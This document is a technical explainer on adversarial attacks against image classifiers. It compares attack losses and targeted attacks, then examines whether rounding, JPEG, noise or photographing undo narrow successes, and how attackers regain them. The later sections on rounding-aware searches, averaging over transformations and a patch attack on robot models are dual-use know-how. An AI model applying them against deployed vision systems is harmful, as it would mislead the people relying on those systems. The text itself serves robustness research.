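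Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 17 attacks on each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if none of them changed its label. Robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than with AutoAttack alone for nine of the models, and 0.99 points lower for the tenth, where it fell from 68.06 to 67.07 percent. For that model, about one test image in a hundred had counted as robust only because AutoAttack missed a way to change its label. These figures count changed labels, so they don't show how small the gaps between classes were before the attacks.

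Weaker attacks leave more such images. Gao and colleagues used steps of 2/255 to attack a small CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. With cross-entropy as the loss, doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 50.54 to 49.36 percent. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap, still with 20 steps, lowered it further to 48.48 percent.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide

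Cross-entropy depends only on the original class's probability, which does not determine the label. A successful candidate that leaves the original class at 0.40 and a rival at 0.45 has a loss of 0.92, while a failed one that leaves them at 0.30 and 0.25 has a loss of 1.20. An attack that keeps the candidate with the higher loss therefore discards the successful one.

Only a sufficiently low or high loss determines whether the predicted label has changed. No other class can lead while the original class has more than half the probability, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. Some other class must lead once the original class has less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the label may or may not have changed at any loss between 0.69 and 2.30. With a thousand classes, that range extends to 6.91.

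The main alternative quantities for an attack to maximize all contain a difference between two classes. In the formulas below, y is the original class, m is the leading wrong class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits.

| Loss | Formula | Logits that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) | all |
| Logit gap | z_m − z_y | original class and leading rival |
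| Difference-of-logits ratio | (z_m − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | original class, leading rival and third-highest |
| Probability gap | p_m − p_y = (e^(z_m) − e^(z_y)) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) | all |

The last three are positive exactly when the label is wrong, but they can rank two failed attempts differently. If the original class has a logit of 5 and the other classes have 4 and 3, the difference-of-logits ratio is −0.5. Lowering the third logit from 3 to 1 raises the ratio to −0.25 but leaves the logit gap at −1.

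### How the gradients differ

PGD follows the sign of the loss's gradient, so the choice of loss matters through the direction it gives. For cross-entropy, the gradient is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes:

∇(−log p_y) = sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each step is therefore meant to raise every wrong class relative to the original at once, with more weight on the more probable classes. A targeted cross-entropy attack instead maximizes log p_m, which raises the target relative to all the other classes.

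Adding the two objectives gives log p_m − log p_y. The shared softmax denominator cancels, leaving z_m − z_y, so the logit gap is the sum of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy objectives with equal weights. The probability gap combines the same two gradients with unequal weights. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p · ∇log p. Applying this to both terms yields

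∇(p_m − p_y) = p_m · ∇(log p_m) + p_y · ∇(−log p_y)

Xie and colleagues derive this identity for their attack. While the original class is well ahead, p_y is the larger weight, so the untargeted part counts for more. As the rival catches up, the weights become equal.

A three-class model shows the effect. Each cell below lists the weights a loss puts on the gradients of the three logits, in the order original class, rival A, rival B.

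| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Probability gap | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | −0.010, 0.006, 0.004 | −0.0158, 0.0119, 0.0039 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.40, 0.36, 0.04 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.40, 0.40, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

Under cross-entropy, rival A never receives more than two thirds of the upward push in these rows, even at the tie, where only A matters for the label. Under the probability gap, A's share rises from 75 to 90 to 100 percent, so the attack spreads the push over several rivals at first and concentrates it on one near the boundary. An attack on the logit gap concentrates on the leading rival from the first step, which is a disadvantage if another class would have been easier to reach.

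With only two classes, the gradients of all three losses point in the same direction. PGD's steps don't depend on the gradients' lengths, so in exact arithmetic they would be identical for all three losses.

### Very confident models and rounding errors

The first row of the table also shows that the probability gap's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For two classes, its slope with respect to the logit gap is 2 · p_y · p_m, which is 0.5 at a tie but about 0.000000004 at a logit gap of −20. The slope is just as small at +20, when the attack has succeeded by a wide margin. Cross-entropy's slope is similarly tiny at −20 but approaches 1 once the prediction flips. The logit gap's slope is 1 everywhere.

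A tiny gradient does not harm PGD as long as its sign is right, but rounding can change the sign. At a logit gap of −20, float32 rounds p_y to exactly 1, so the original class's weight under cross-entropy, p_y − 1, becomes 0, while the rival's tiny weight remains nonzero. The computed step raises the rival's logit but no longer lowers the original's. At larger gaps, the rival's probability underflows, meaning that it is too small for the format and becomes 0. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the underflow thresholds at logit gaps of about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

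Their remedy keeps cross-entropy but first multiplies all the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the current difference between the two highest logits. The attack treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. With t = 1, a two-class output with a gap of −20 becomes one with a gap of −1, and its probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, which float32 can represent accurately. An earlier version of the method fixed t at 1, but the 2025 version recalculates it at every step to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error.

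For an image that the model still classifies correctly, the quantity to maximize is (t/Δ) · (1 − p), where p is the leading class's probability after rescaling. Increasing t raises the first factor but lowers the second. With two classes, the best value is t = 1.28, and t = 1 already reaches 97 percent of the maximum. This may be why the refinement added little. Across 30 defended models, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with the fixed value, and on two ImageNet models robust accuracy rose slightly.

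Both versions improved greatly on cross-entropy in one extreme case. Against 100 steps of PGD, a CIFAR-10 model called neural level sets kept 79.12 percent accuracy with cross-entropy, 45.10 percent with the difference-of-logits ratio, 40.07 percent with the logit gap and 40.12 percent with the recalculated scale. About half of the model's apparent robustness under cross-entropy was due to the weakness of that attack. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.64 to 3.19 points lower with the recalculated scale than with cross-entropy.

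Rounding probably does not explain most of these smaller gains. The typical defended models that Schwinn and colleagues examined had an average confidence of about two thirds, which corresponds to logit gaps far below the level where float32 loses the gradient. But with three or more classes, the rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. At probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it raises the leading rival's share of the upward push from 60 to 69 percent. At 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, it raises that share from 66 percent to almost 100. Near the boundary, the rescaled cross-entropy therefore concentrates on one rival, much as the probability gap does.

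Yu and colleagues state that their loss consistently beats cross-entropy, and their figures support this for 29 of the 30 models. The exception is an MNIST model, where they list robust accuracy of 93.06 percent for cross-entropy and 93.07 percent for their loss. They mark this result as an improvement, although the higher accuracy means their attack was slightly weaker. They also analyse targeted attacks but tested only untargeted ones.

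The plain logit gap is less dependable than it appears in the extreme cases. It was a weaker objective than cross-entropy on 12 of the 30 models, usually by less than half a point. Schwinn and colleagues found similarly mixed results on their 19 models. On one model with unusually large logits, accuracy under attack was 19.12 percent with cross-entropy, 0.10 percent with the logit gap and 0.05 percent with the difference-of-logits ratio. On another with logits near zero, the figures were 52.33, 47.78 and 21.33 percent in the same order, so the logit gap exposed only a small part of the model's weakness. Cross-entropy was the best of the three on four other models.

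### A separate attack for each wrong class

The logit gap in its usual form always follows whichever wrong class is leading at the moment. Gao and colleagues argue that this is shortsighted, since a class that starts in third or fourth place may be easier to reach. Their Minimum-Margin attack, published in 2022, fixes one wrong class t, maximizes z_t − z_y for it, and repeats this for other classes. In a comparison using 20 steps of PGD, attacking each class separately gave the highest success rate on all four image collections:

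| Collection | Cross-entropy | Gap to leading rival | Gap for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27 percent | 49.13 percent | 51.36 percent |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 percent | 74.55 percent | 76.52 percent |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.89 percent | 45.08 percent | 47.56 percent |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 78.78 percent | 81.19 percent | 82.97 percent |

These success rates appear to include images that the model already got wrong before the attack. In a related test on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, Gao and colleagues report 5,219 successes and a robust accuracy of 47.81 percent, which together account for every image. The attack in the last column also has an advantage in computing time, since targeting nine wrong classes can take nine times as many steps as targeting one. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than from the loss.

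To save time, the full attack ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the clean image, tries the most probable first and stops at the first success. It also halves the step size when progress slows. On CIFAR-10, trying only the top three classes achieved 99.13 percent of the success of trying all nine, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, it achieved 99.49 percent of the success of trying every wrong class, in 3 percent of the time. With three targets, the attack reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.69 percent in 126 seconds. AutoAttack reduced it to 46.43 percent in 3,885 seconds, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 51.14 percent in 60 seconds.

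An attack on CIFAR-10 can achieve much by targeting only a few classes, because the dataset's classes tend to be confused in pairs. Across many models, Schwinn and colleagues' untargeted attack caused an average of 243 cat pictures to be misclassified as dogs and only 8 as cars. This is partly because the attack seldom explores less obvious classes. Adding random noise to the model's outputs during the search made the attack try more directions and cut accuracy on the model with near-zero logits from 18.13 to 7.54 percent.

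### Ranking targets by distance

The most probable wrong class is not always the nearest, which is why DeepFool divides each gap by the size of its gradient at every step. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, make the same calculation once, at the clean image, to decide which classes a stronger attack should target:

score for class t = (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖

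A lower score means a shorter estimated distance. MALT computes the score for the 100 most probable wrong classes and targets the nine with the lowest scores. It attacks them with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes the difference-of-logits ratio. AutoAttack also targets nine classes, but it chooses the most probable wrong ones. In two of Melamed and colleagues' examples, AutoAttack failed, while MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

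The ranking is exact for a linear model and the L2 distance. The experiments used L∞ budgets on neural networks, where the ranking is an approximation that depends on the gradients staying similar along the attack's path. On robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gradient changed little between neighboring points, but the changes added up over a whole adversarial step. In the example with the 52nd class, the logits followed a visibly less linear path than in most other examples.

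Across nine models, MALT flipped every image that AutoAttack flipped and a few more, lowering robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points, or at most 7 images in 10,000. The larger benefit is speed. MALT ran about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. To isolate the effect of the ranking, Melamed and colleagues ran the same attack on one ImageNet model but targeted the nine most probable classes. Robust accuracy was 59.94 percent with this usual ranking and 59.84 percent with MALT's.

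### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack (PMA) maximizes the probability gap in two stages. The first maximizes only one term of the gap, either p_m or −p_y, alternating between them when the attack restarts from a new random point. The second maximizes the full difference, p_m − p_y, starting from where the first ended.

Their main experiments used a single run of 100 steps, with 25 in the first stage. According to their pseudocode, the first stage of the first run lowers p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so PGD takes the same steps for both, apart from rounding. PMA with a single run therefore amounts to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability gap. Splitting the same 100 steps among two or five runs made the attack weaker.

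They tested 29 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. With ordinary PGD, the probability gap lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, the logit gap and the difference-of-logits ratio. The average difference on ImageNet was 1.22 points. This comparison leaves out the rescaled cross-entropy with t fixed at 1, which beats the probability gap on 28 of the 29 models in a separate comparison in the same paper, also under ordinary PGD. The exception is an ImageNet model that kept 59.20 percent accuracy under the probability gap and 62.53 percent under the rescaled loss.

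The full two-stage attack was stronger than either loss under ordinary PGD, and it came close to AutoAttack while taking about 3 percent as long. Xie and colleagues write that it surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but in their results it won on two, by 0.03 points each, and tied on the third at 71.10 percent. AutoAttack was stronger on the other 26 models, by up to 0.37 points. When they followed PMA with a targeted attack on nine classes, the combination beat AutoAttack on all 29 models by 0.02 to 0.15 points and took a quarter as long.

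The choice of attack made more difference on unfamiliar images. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned pictures from the web and ran five ImageNet models on them. The pictures had no ImageNet labels, so the model's prediction before the attack served as the original class. PMA changed 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points more predictions than PGD with cross-entropy did. Many of these pictures may not show anything from ImageNet's classes, so the result is weak evidence about robustness on the task the models were trained for.

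### Are logits or probabilities better?

Gao and colleagues also compared seven ways of scaling the gap. Unscaled logits did best, with 5,219 successes on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,172 for the probability gap and 5,078 for the difference-of-logits ratio. Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their closest match to a controlled test, they compared PMA with an earlier two-stage attack that follows the same procedure with logits. PMA was stronger on all 29 models, by 0.01 to 0.55 points.

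| | Gao and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | one ResNet-18 | 29 defended models |
| Number of classes | 10 | 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| Steps | 20 | 100, with shrinking step size |
| Wrong class in the loss | each one in turn | the leading one at each step |
| Better gap | logits, by 0.47 points | probabilities, by 0.03 to 1.56 points under ordinary PGD |

Much of the disagreement could come from how the attacks treat the wrong class. The probability gap has an advantage in an untargeted attack because its gradient gives some weight to wrong classes other than the leading one. An attack that targets each class in turn already covers those classes, so the extra terms may only divert it from its current target. Consistent with this explanation, when Xie and colleagues added a targeted attack to PMA on the ten CIFAR-10 models, the final robust accuracy differed by at most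 0.06 points whether that attack used logits, probabilities or the difference-of-logits ratio. However, PMA had already flipped most of the vulnerable images, so the choice could have had little effect on the result.

Neither paper compares the two gaps for each target separately, with the same number of steps, on models with hundreds of classes, so it is unclear whether the better scale depends on the choice of target, the number of classes or the models themselves. On CIFAR-10, the choice of scale makes little practical difference. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the logit gap flipped 51 images that the probability gap missed, and missed 4 that the probability gap flipped, so running both would have added only 4 successes to the logit gap's 5,219.

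## Which changes to an image undo a narrow success?

The attacks described so far pass the image to the model directly from memory. Saving, uploading or printing the image changes its values again before a model receives it, and each change can shift the gap between the wrong class and the original one. The original label returns if the original class moves back ahead. In a narrow success the wrong class leads by only a little, so a small shift can be enough, but the size of the shift depends on the kind of change and the pattern of the perturbation.

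### Saving to 8-bit pixels

An ordinary image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving an image rounds every value to the nearest level, where one level is 1/255. In the linear example, the gap starts at −2 and rises by 0.39 for each level that all the values move in the harmful direction. The minimum-distance attack stops at the tie, 5.1 levels from the original. The original's values are whole numbers, so rounding reduces each change to 5 levels, which lowers the gap to −0.04 and restores the original label. DeepFool's result at 5.2/255 rounds to the same image. The PGD result at 6/255 already consists of whole levels, so rounding doesn't change it and its gap stays at 0.35.

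Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, so in this model it can lower the gap by at most 100 × 0.5/255, or 0.20. It approaches that limit only when it pushes most values back in the same direction. If the rounding errors were unrelated, they would largely cancel, and the gap would typically shift by about 0.002. The worst case in practice is a perturbation smaller than half a level everywhere, because rounding then restores the original image exactly.

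Minimum-distance attacks on large pictures come close to that case. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues found that their boundary projection attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.16 on ImageNet when pixels could take any value. The ImageNet pictures have 268,203 color values each, so the root-mean-square change is about 0.08 levels. On MNIST, the same attack needed a distance of 1.35, a root-mean-square change of about 12 levels across 784 pixels, and rounding raised the distance only to 1.37.

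Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the damage for 20 publicly available tools that search for adversarial images. They ran each tool with its default settings and checked its successes again after rounding. Fourteen tools lost successes, and eight lost more than half of them. These five ran on 100 ImageNet pictures:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
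|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| DeepFool | 100 percent | 23 percent |
| Boundary attack | 100 percent | 28 percent |
| NES-PGD (PGD with estimated gradients) | 100 percent | 53 percent |
| Basic iterative method | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The three attacks with the heaviest losses in this table all finish near the boundary. The basic iterative method, a form of PGD that starts from the original image, changes pixels by whole levels, so rounding doesn't change its images and would undo none of its successes even if its gaps were tiny. The tools also attacked different models, and Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair.

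Carlini and Wagner reported that rounding pixel values only slightly degrades their adversarial examples. Bu and colleagues say that remark was based on MNIST, where the attack changes pixels by many levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack also tried to repair images that rounding had damaged, and its published success rates count only rounded images.

Rounding can also cost distance instead of the label. When the changes are large compared with one level, the rounding error behaves like independent noise with a mean square of Δ²/12, where Δ is 1/255. Zhang and colleagues derive the expected squared distance after rounding as

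ρ² + n·Δ²/12

where ρ is the L2 distance before rounding and n the number of color values. For their ImageNet pictures the second term is 0.34, so an image at distance 1 moves to about 1.16. With an L2 budget of 1, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 23 percent to zero when they required whole levels, even though it still changed every label at some distance.

### JPEG compression

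JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to rapid changes between neighboring pixels. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, with coarser rounding for finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

Suppose compression removed the same share of every change in the linear example. An attack that ends with a gap g has raised the gap by g + 2, so it can lose g/(g + 2) of its perturbation before the original label returns. That share is 15 percent for the result at 6/255, 36 percent for the result at 8/255, and zero for the minimum-distance result. JPEG also alters the underlying picture, which can raise or lower the gap.

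How much of the perturbation JPEG removes depends on its pattern. If the weights in the linear model alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, the perturbation is a fine checkerboard, and JPEG removes much of it. If weights of the same sign are grouped in large patches, the perturbation is smooth and mostly survives. Both perturbations have the same size and produce the same gap.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked the ImageNet classifier OverFeat with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. They then compressed the images at JPG quality 75. The classifier labeled 58 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

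| Change per color value | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23 percent | 48 percent |
| 5/255 | 11 percent | 26 percent |
| 10/255 | 9 percent | 17 percent |

JPEG compression can undo an attack even when the gap is wide, as one of their pictures shows. For a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the classifier first gave the correct class a probability of 0.99. After a change of 1/255 per value, it gave "rock crab" 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006, a logit gap of about 9.6. JPEG compression restored "agama" to 0.96, so the gap must have fallen by at least 12.8, far more than is needed to undo a near tie.

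Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would restore accuracy. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled it among the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy was 7 percent with the shuffled change and 48 percent with real compression. Both changes contained the same values, so the recovery depended on which pixels changed and in which direction.

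Accuracy after compression also depends on which parts of the image are compressed most. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) compared encoders on 300 ImageNet pictures, with every attack set to a root-mean-square change of 0.02. Accuracy recovered to 52 percent with ordinary JPEG at its most effective quality setting, and to 82 percent with an encoder that compressed the background more heavily than the main object. They did not measure the gaps between classes.

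*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) applied JPEG compression to cat pictures that several black-box attacks had made a classifier label "dog". An image counted as surviving if the classifier's confidence fell by less than 0.05. Very few images from two versions of the SimBA attack survived, while most images from another attack, ECLIPSE, lost little confidence. This criterion tracks changes in the gap more closely than a count of labels does, but an image with a wide gap can fail it and still keep the wrong label.

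### Random noise

Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 to every value of the linear model's input. The standard deviation of the resulting shift in the gap is the Euclidean length of the weights times that of the noise:

1.80 × 4/255 = 0.028

A gap of 0.01 is about a third of a standard deviation above zero, so the original label returns about 36 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.35, the original label returns only if the shift exceeds twelve standard deviations, which almost never happens. The noise would have to be about 50/255 per value for the original label to return even 16 percent of the time.

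A chosen perturbation of 4/255 per value shifts the gap by 100 × 4/255, or 1.57, which is about 55 times as much as a random perturbation of the same size. The attack gives every change the sign that helps it, so 3,072 small contributions add up. Random changes help about as often as they hurt, so most of them cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of values. The ratio is therefore the square root of 3,072, or about 55. For a picture with 268,203 values and equally strong weights, it would be 518, so choosing the direction helps more in larger pictures.

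This also explains why rounding can undo an attack more often than much larger noise. Noise of 4/255 restores the original label of DeepFool's result about 8 percent of the time. Rounding changes each value by only 0.2/255 but restores the label every time, because all the changes point back toward the original image.

| Result in the linear example | Logit gap | Gap after rounding | Chance that noise restores the label | Share of an evenly reduced perturbation it can lose |
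|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance, 5.1/255 | 0 | −0.04 | 50 percent | none |
| DeepFool, 5.2/255 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| PGD, 6/255 | 0.35 | 0.35 | almost none | 15 percent |
| PGD, 8/255 | 1.14 | 1.14 | almost none | 36 percent |

On a real network, noise can also shift the average gap because of curvature. The calculation therefore helps explain why noise is weak, but it does not predict the effect of noise on a particular model.

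A defender can also choose the direction of the change. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack an adversarial image a second time. They lower the confidence of its current class until the label changes, and take the new label as their estimate of the original. In the linear example, this second attack needs almost no change if it starts from the tie, but 2.9/255 per value if it starts from the full PGD result. They expect more difficulty with black-box attacks that finish far from the boundary and with targeted attacks toward classes to which the model assigns low probability, but they report consistent results across image and speech tasks. They assume that another system has already identified the input as adversarial.

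### Printing and photographing

When an image is printed and photographed, the ink, lighting, lens and sensor all change it, and software may then crop and resize it. Some of these steps blur the image. In the linear model, if one value has risen by 5 levels and its neighbor has fallen by 5, averaging the two removes both changes and their contribution to the gap. Blur removes much less of a smooth perturbation. A change in brightness adds roughly the same amount to every value, which barely affects the gap if the positive and negative weights balance.

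Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the whole process on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They printed clean and attacked pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used codes in the corners to crop each picture automatically. They took the photos by hand in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling angle or distance. Each setting used 102 pictures.

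Their measure, the destruction rate, covers only pictures that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it. It is the share of these that the model gets right again after they are photographed. They compared the single-step attack, the basic iterative method, and an iterative attack that targets the class the model considers least likely. They repeated the experiment with pictures on which the attack had succeeded with high confidence, meaning that the model gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.8.

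| Attack | Budget | Destruction rate, random pictures | Destruction rate, confident successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 16/255 | 12.5 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Single step | 2/255 | 61.1 percent | 49.5 percent |
| Basic iterative | 16/255 | 40.4 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Basic iterative | 2/255 | 71.7 percent | 80.8 percent |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 72.2 percent | 87.5 percent |
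| Least likely class | 2/255 | 82.1 percent | 93.1 percent |

The single-step attack survived being photographed best, even though iterative attacks are usually stronger on the digital image. When the single-step attack had a budget of 16/255, the model misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographed pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which the camera is more likely to destroy.

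"Adversarial examples in the physical world" tested single transformations on 1,000 images attacked with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. Changing brightness or contrast undid under 5 percent of the single-step and basic iterative attacks, and under 20 percent of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80 or 90 percent of the iterative attacks.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same measure while varying the distance and angle of the camera, and found that most attacks became much less effective. Moving the camera changes which part of the perturbation falls on each pixel, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment can lose its effect.

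### Is the small gap responsible?

Attacks with larger budgets survive better in most of these experiments, but a larger budget usually also allows a wider gap. As the budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, the single-step destruction rate fell from 61.1 to 12.5 percent, which could be due to the wider gap, the larger perturbation or both.

The confident pictures give a better comparison because they include no narrow successes. A probability of 0.8 for the wrong class guarantees a probability gap of at least 0.6 and a logit gap of at least 1.39. If small gaps were the main cause of the losses, the destruction rate should be lower for these pictures than for random ones. For the single-step attack, it was lower by 7 to 19 points at all four budgets tested. This attack changes almost every value by the full budget, so the perturbations are nearly the same size in both groups, and the result supports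 the idea that the gap matters.

For the iterative attacks, the rate was higher among the confident pictures in all eight settings, which is hard to reconcile with the gap as the main cause. Averaged over those settings, accuracy on unattacked pictures after photographing was about 93 or 94 percent of its previous level in both groups, so the confident pictures were not simply easier to recognize. Each rate rests on about a hundred pictures or fewer, so a single comparison could mislead, but the direction was the same in all eight. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through precise combinations of pixel changes that photographing destroys.

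Other evidence suggests that the size of the perturbation matters. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) measured how far an attack moves a network's internal activations from their clean values. Coarser rounding reduced that distance when the perturbation was small but increased it when the perturbation was large. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, where the attacks were equal in size, the location of the compression also mattered.

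These findings fit together if a transformation shrinks the gap and the attack fails when the gap is used up. How much the gap shrinks depends on the size and pattern of the perturbation, so an image with a wide gap built from fine detail can revert while one with a narrow gap and a smooth perturbation stays adversarial. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) attributes the sensitivity of adversarial images to their closeness to the boundary, which accounts for the size of the gap but not for how much a transformation shrinks it. None of these experiments varied the required gap while keeping the size and pattern of the perturbation fixed, so how much of the fragility each factor explains is unknown from these results.

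In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) use "reversibility" to mean how often an observer can guess the original class from the adversarial class alone, without changing the image. On a model with 365 kinds of scene, the observer's best guess was right for 15.80 percent of the images from an untargeted single-step attack. This fell to 8.29 percent when the wrong class had to reach a probability of 0.9. They think the stricter requirement forces the attack to choose less predictable classes. The result links confidence to the choice of class, but it is not evidence that a wide gap helps an attack survive compression or a camera.

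### How an attacker can recover the loss

An attacker who knows that the image will be rounded can search among whole levels from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 100 steps of boundary projection. The average L2 distance was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end, and 0.32 when they rounded after every step, so that later steps could correct the damage. Rounding tends to erase steps with an L2 length below about 0.1 on images of this size. Adjusting the step lengths to allow for this reduced the distance to 0.28. All three versions succeeded on every image.

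A finished image can also be repaired by changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, as Carlini and Wagner do. In the linear example, moving 308 of the 3,072 values from 5 levels to 6 is enough to bring the gap back above zero. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, instead of always rounding to the nearest whole number. If this moved every value in the example away from the original, the result would be the image at 6/255, which has a gap of 0.35.

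Requiring a larger gap works even when the attacker doesn't know exactly what will happen to the image. In the linear example, a κ of 0.2 is enough to withstand the worst possible rounding error and adds only half a level of distance. Withstanding a transformation that removes half the perturbation would require a κ of 2, which the attack can't achieve within the budget of 8/255.

For compression and cameras, an attacker can include the transformation in the search. The objective becomes the average gap after a random transformation T, such as a blur, a change of lighting or a small rotation:

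maximize the average over T of gap( T(x + δ) )

At each step, the attack samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average gradient. This favors perturbations that work under many conditions over those that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels.

An attack that accounts for a blur can recover part of the loss, but not always all of it. If two neighboring values have weights of 3 and −1 in the gap, an attack that ignores the blur raises the first by d and lowers the second by d, which would add 4d to the gap without the blur. But if the blur replaces both values with their average, the gap gains nothing, because the average hasn't changed. An attack that accounts for the blur raises both values by d, which adds 3d − d = 2d to the gap, half of what was possible without the blur.

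JPEG is also difficult to attack because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song got around this with a smooth approximation of JPEG. According to *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), their perturbations survive compression and greatly weaken JPEG as a defense.

The recovery was only partial in a recent test on robots. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, using an adversarial patch placed in the scene. At JPEG quality 50, the ordinary attack succeeded 2 percent of the time. Including JPEG in the optimization raised this to 28.7 percent, still well below the attack's success rate without compression. The test measures how much success an adaptive attack regains, but there is no class gap to compare because these models output movements instead of class scores.

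Compressing an image can weaken an attack, but it can also make the model less accurate. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested detectors that separate generated pictures from real ones. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved their performance under attack, but stronger compression hurt the detectors more than it helped them, and they generally still misclassified the attacked fakes.

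The order of compression and attack also matters, because compression cannot remove a perturbation added afterward. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compressing an image first makes the model easier to attack. The paper's text describes equal budgets, but its default settings give ordinary PGD a budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) and 5 steps, and PGD on JPEG images a budget of 0.02 and 10 steps. Any comparison run with those defaults would favor the attack on compressed images, however compression affects the gap between classes.

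## Why can the same input get a different label on a second run?

Saving, printing or photographing an image changes its pixel values, which can change its label. The label can also change when the values stay the same, because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and some hardware does not fix that order. These rounding differences usually shift the class scores far less than compression or a camera does, so they matter mainly when the top two classes are nearly tied, as they are for the inputs that minimum-distance attacks produce.

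### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after every operation, and the wrong class's logit is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100. If the computer adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then subtracts 100 and gets 0. If it adds 100 and −100 first, it gets 0.4. When the original class's logit is 0.2, the gap is −0.2 in the first order and 0.2 in the second, so the attack fails in the first and succeeds in the second, even though the input and the model are the same.

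Float32 behaves the same way, with about seven significant digits. It cannot store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Few logits involve such extreme cancellation, but each logit is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and each addition may round the result.

A standard bound limits the total error. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

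n × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is 0.00000006 for float32. The linear example adds 3,072 products whose absolute values total at most 100, so rounding can shift its gap by at most about 0.02. DeepFool's result, with a gap of 0.04, keeps its label in any order, while the minimum-distance result at the tie may not. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound because upward and downward rounding largely cancel.

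The order of the additions varies because graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among many groups of threads. Each group adds up its own share and then adds the result to a common total with an atomic operation, which lets only one group update the total at a time. This prevents lost updates but does not fix the order of the groups, which depends on when each one finishes and therefore on how the processor schedules its work.

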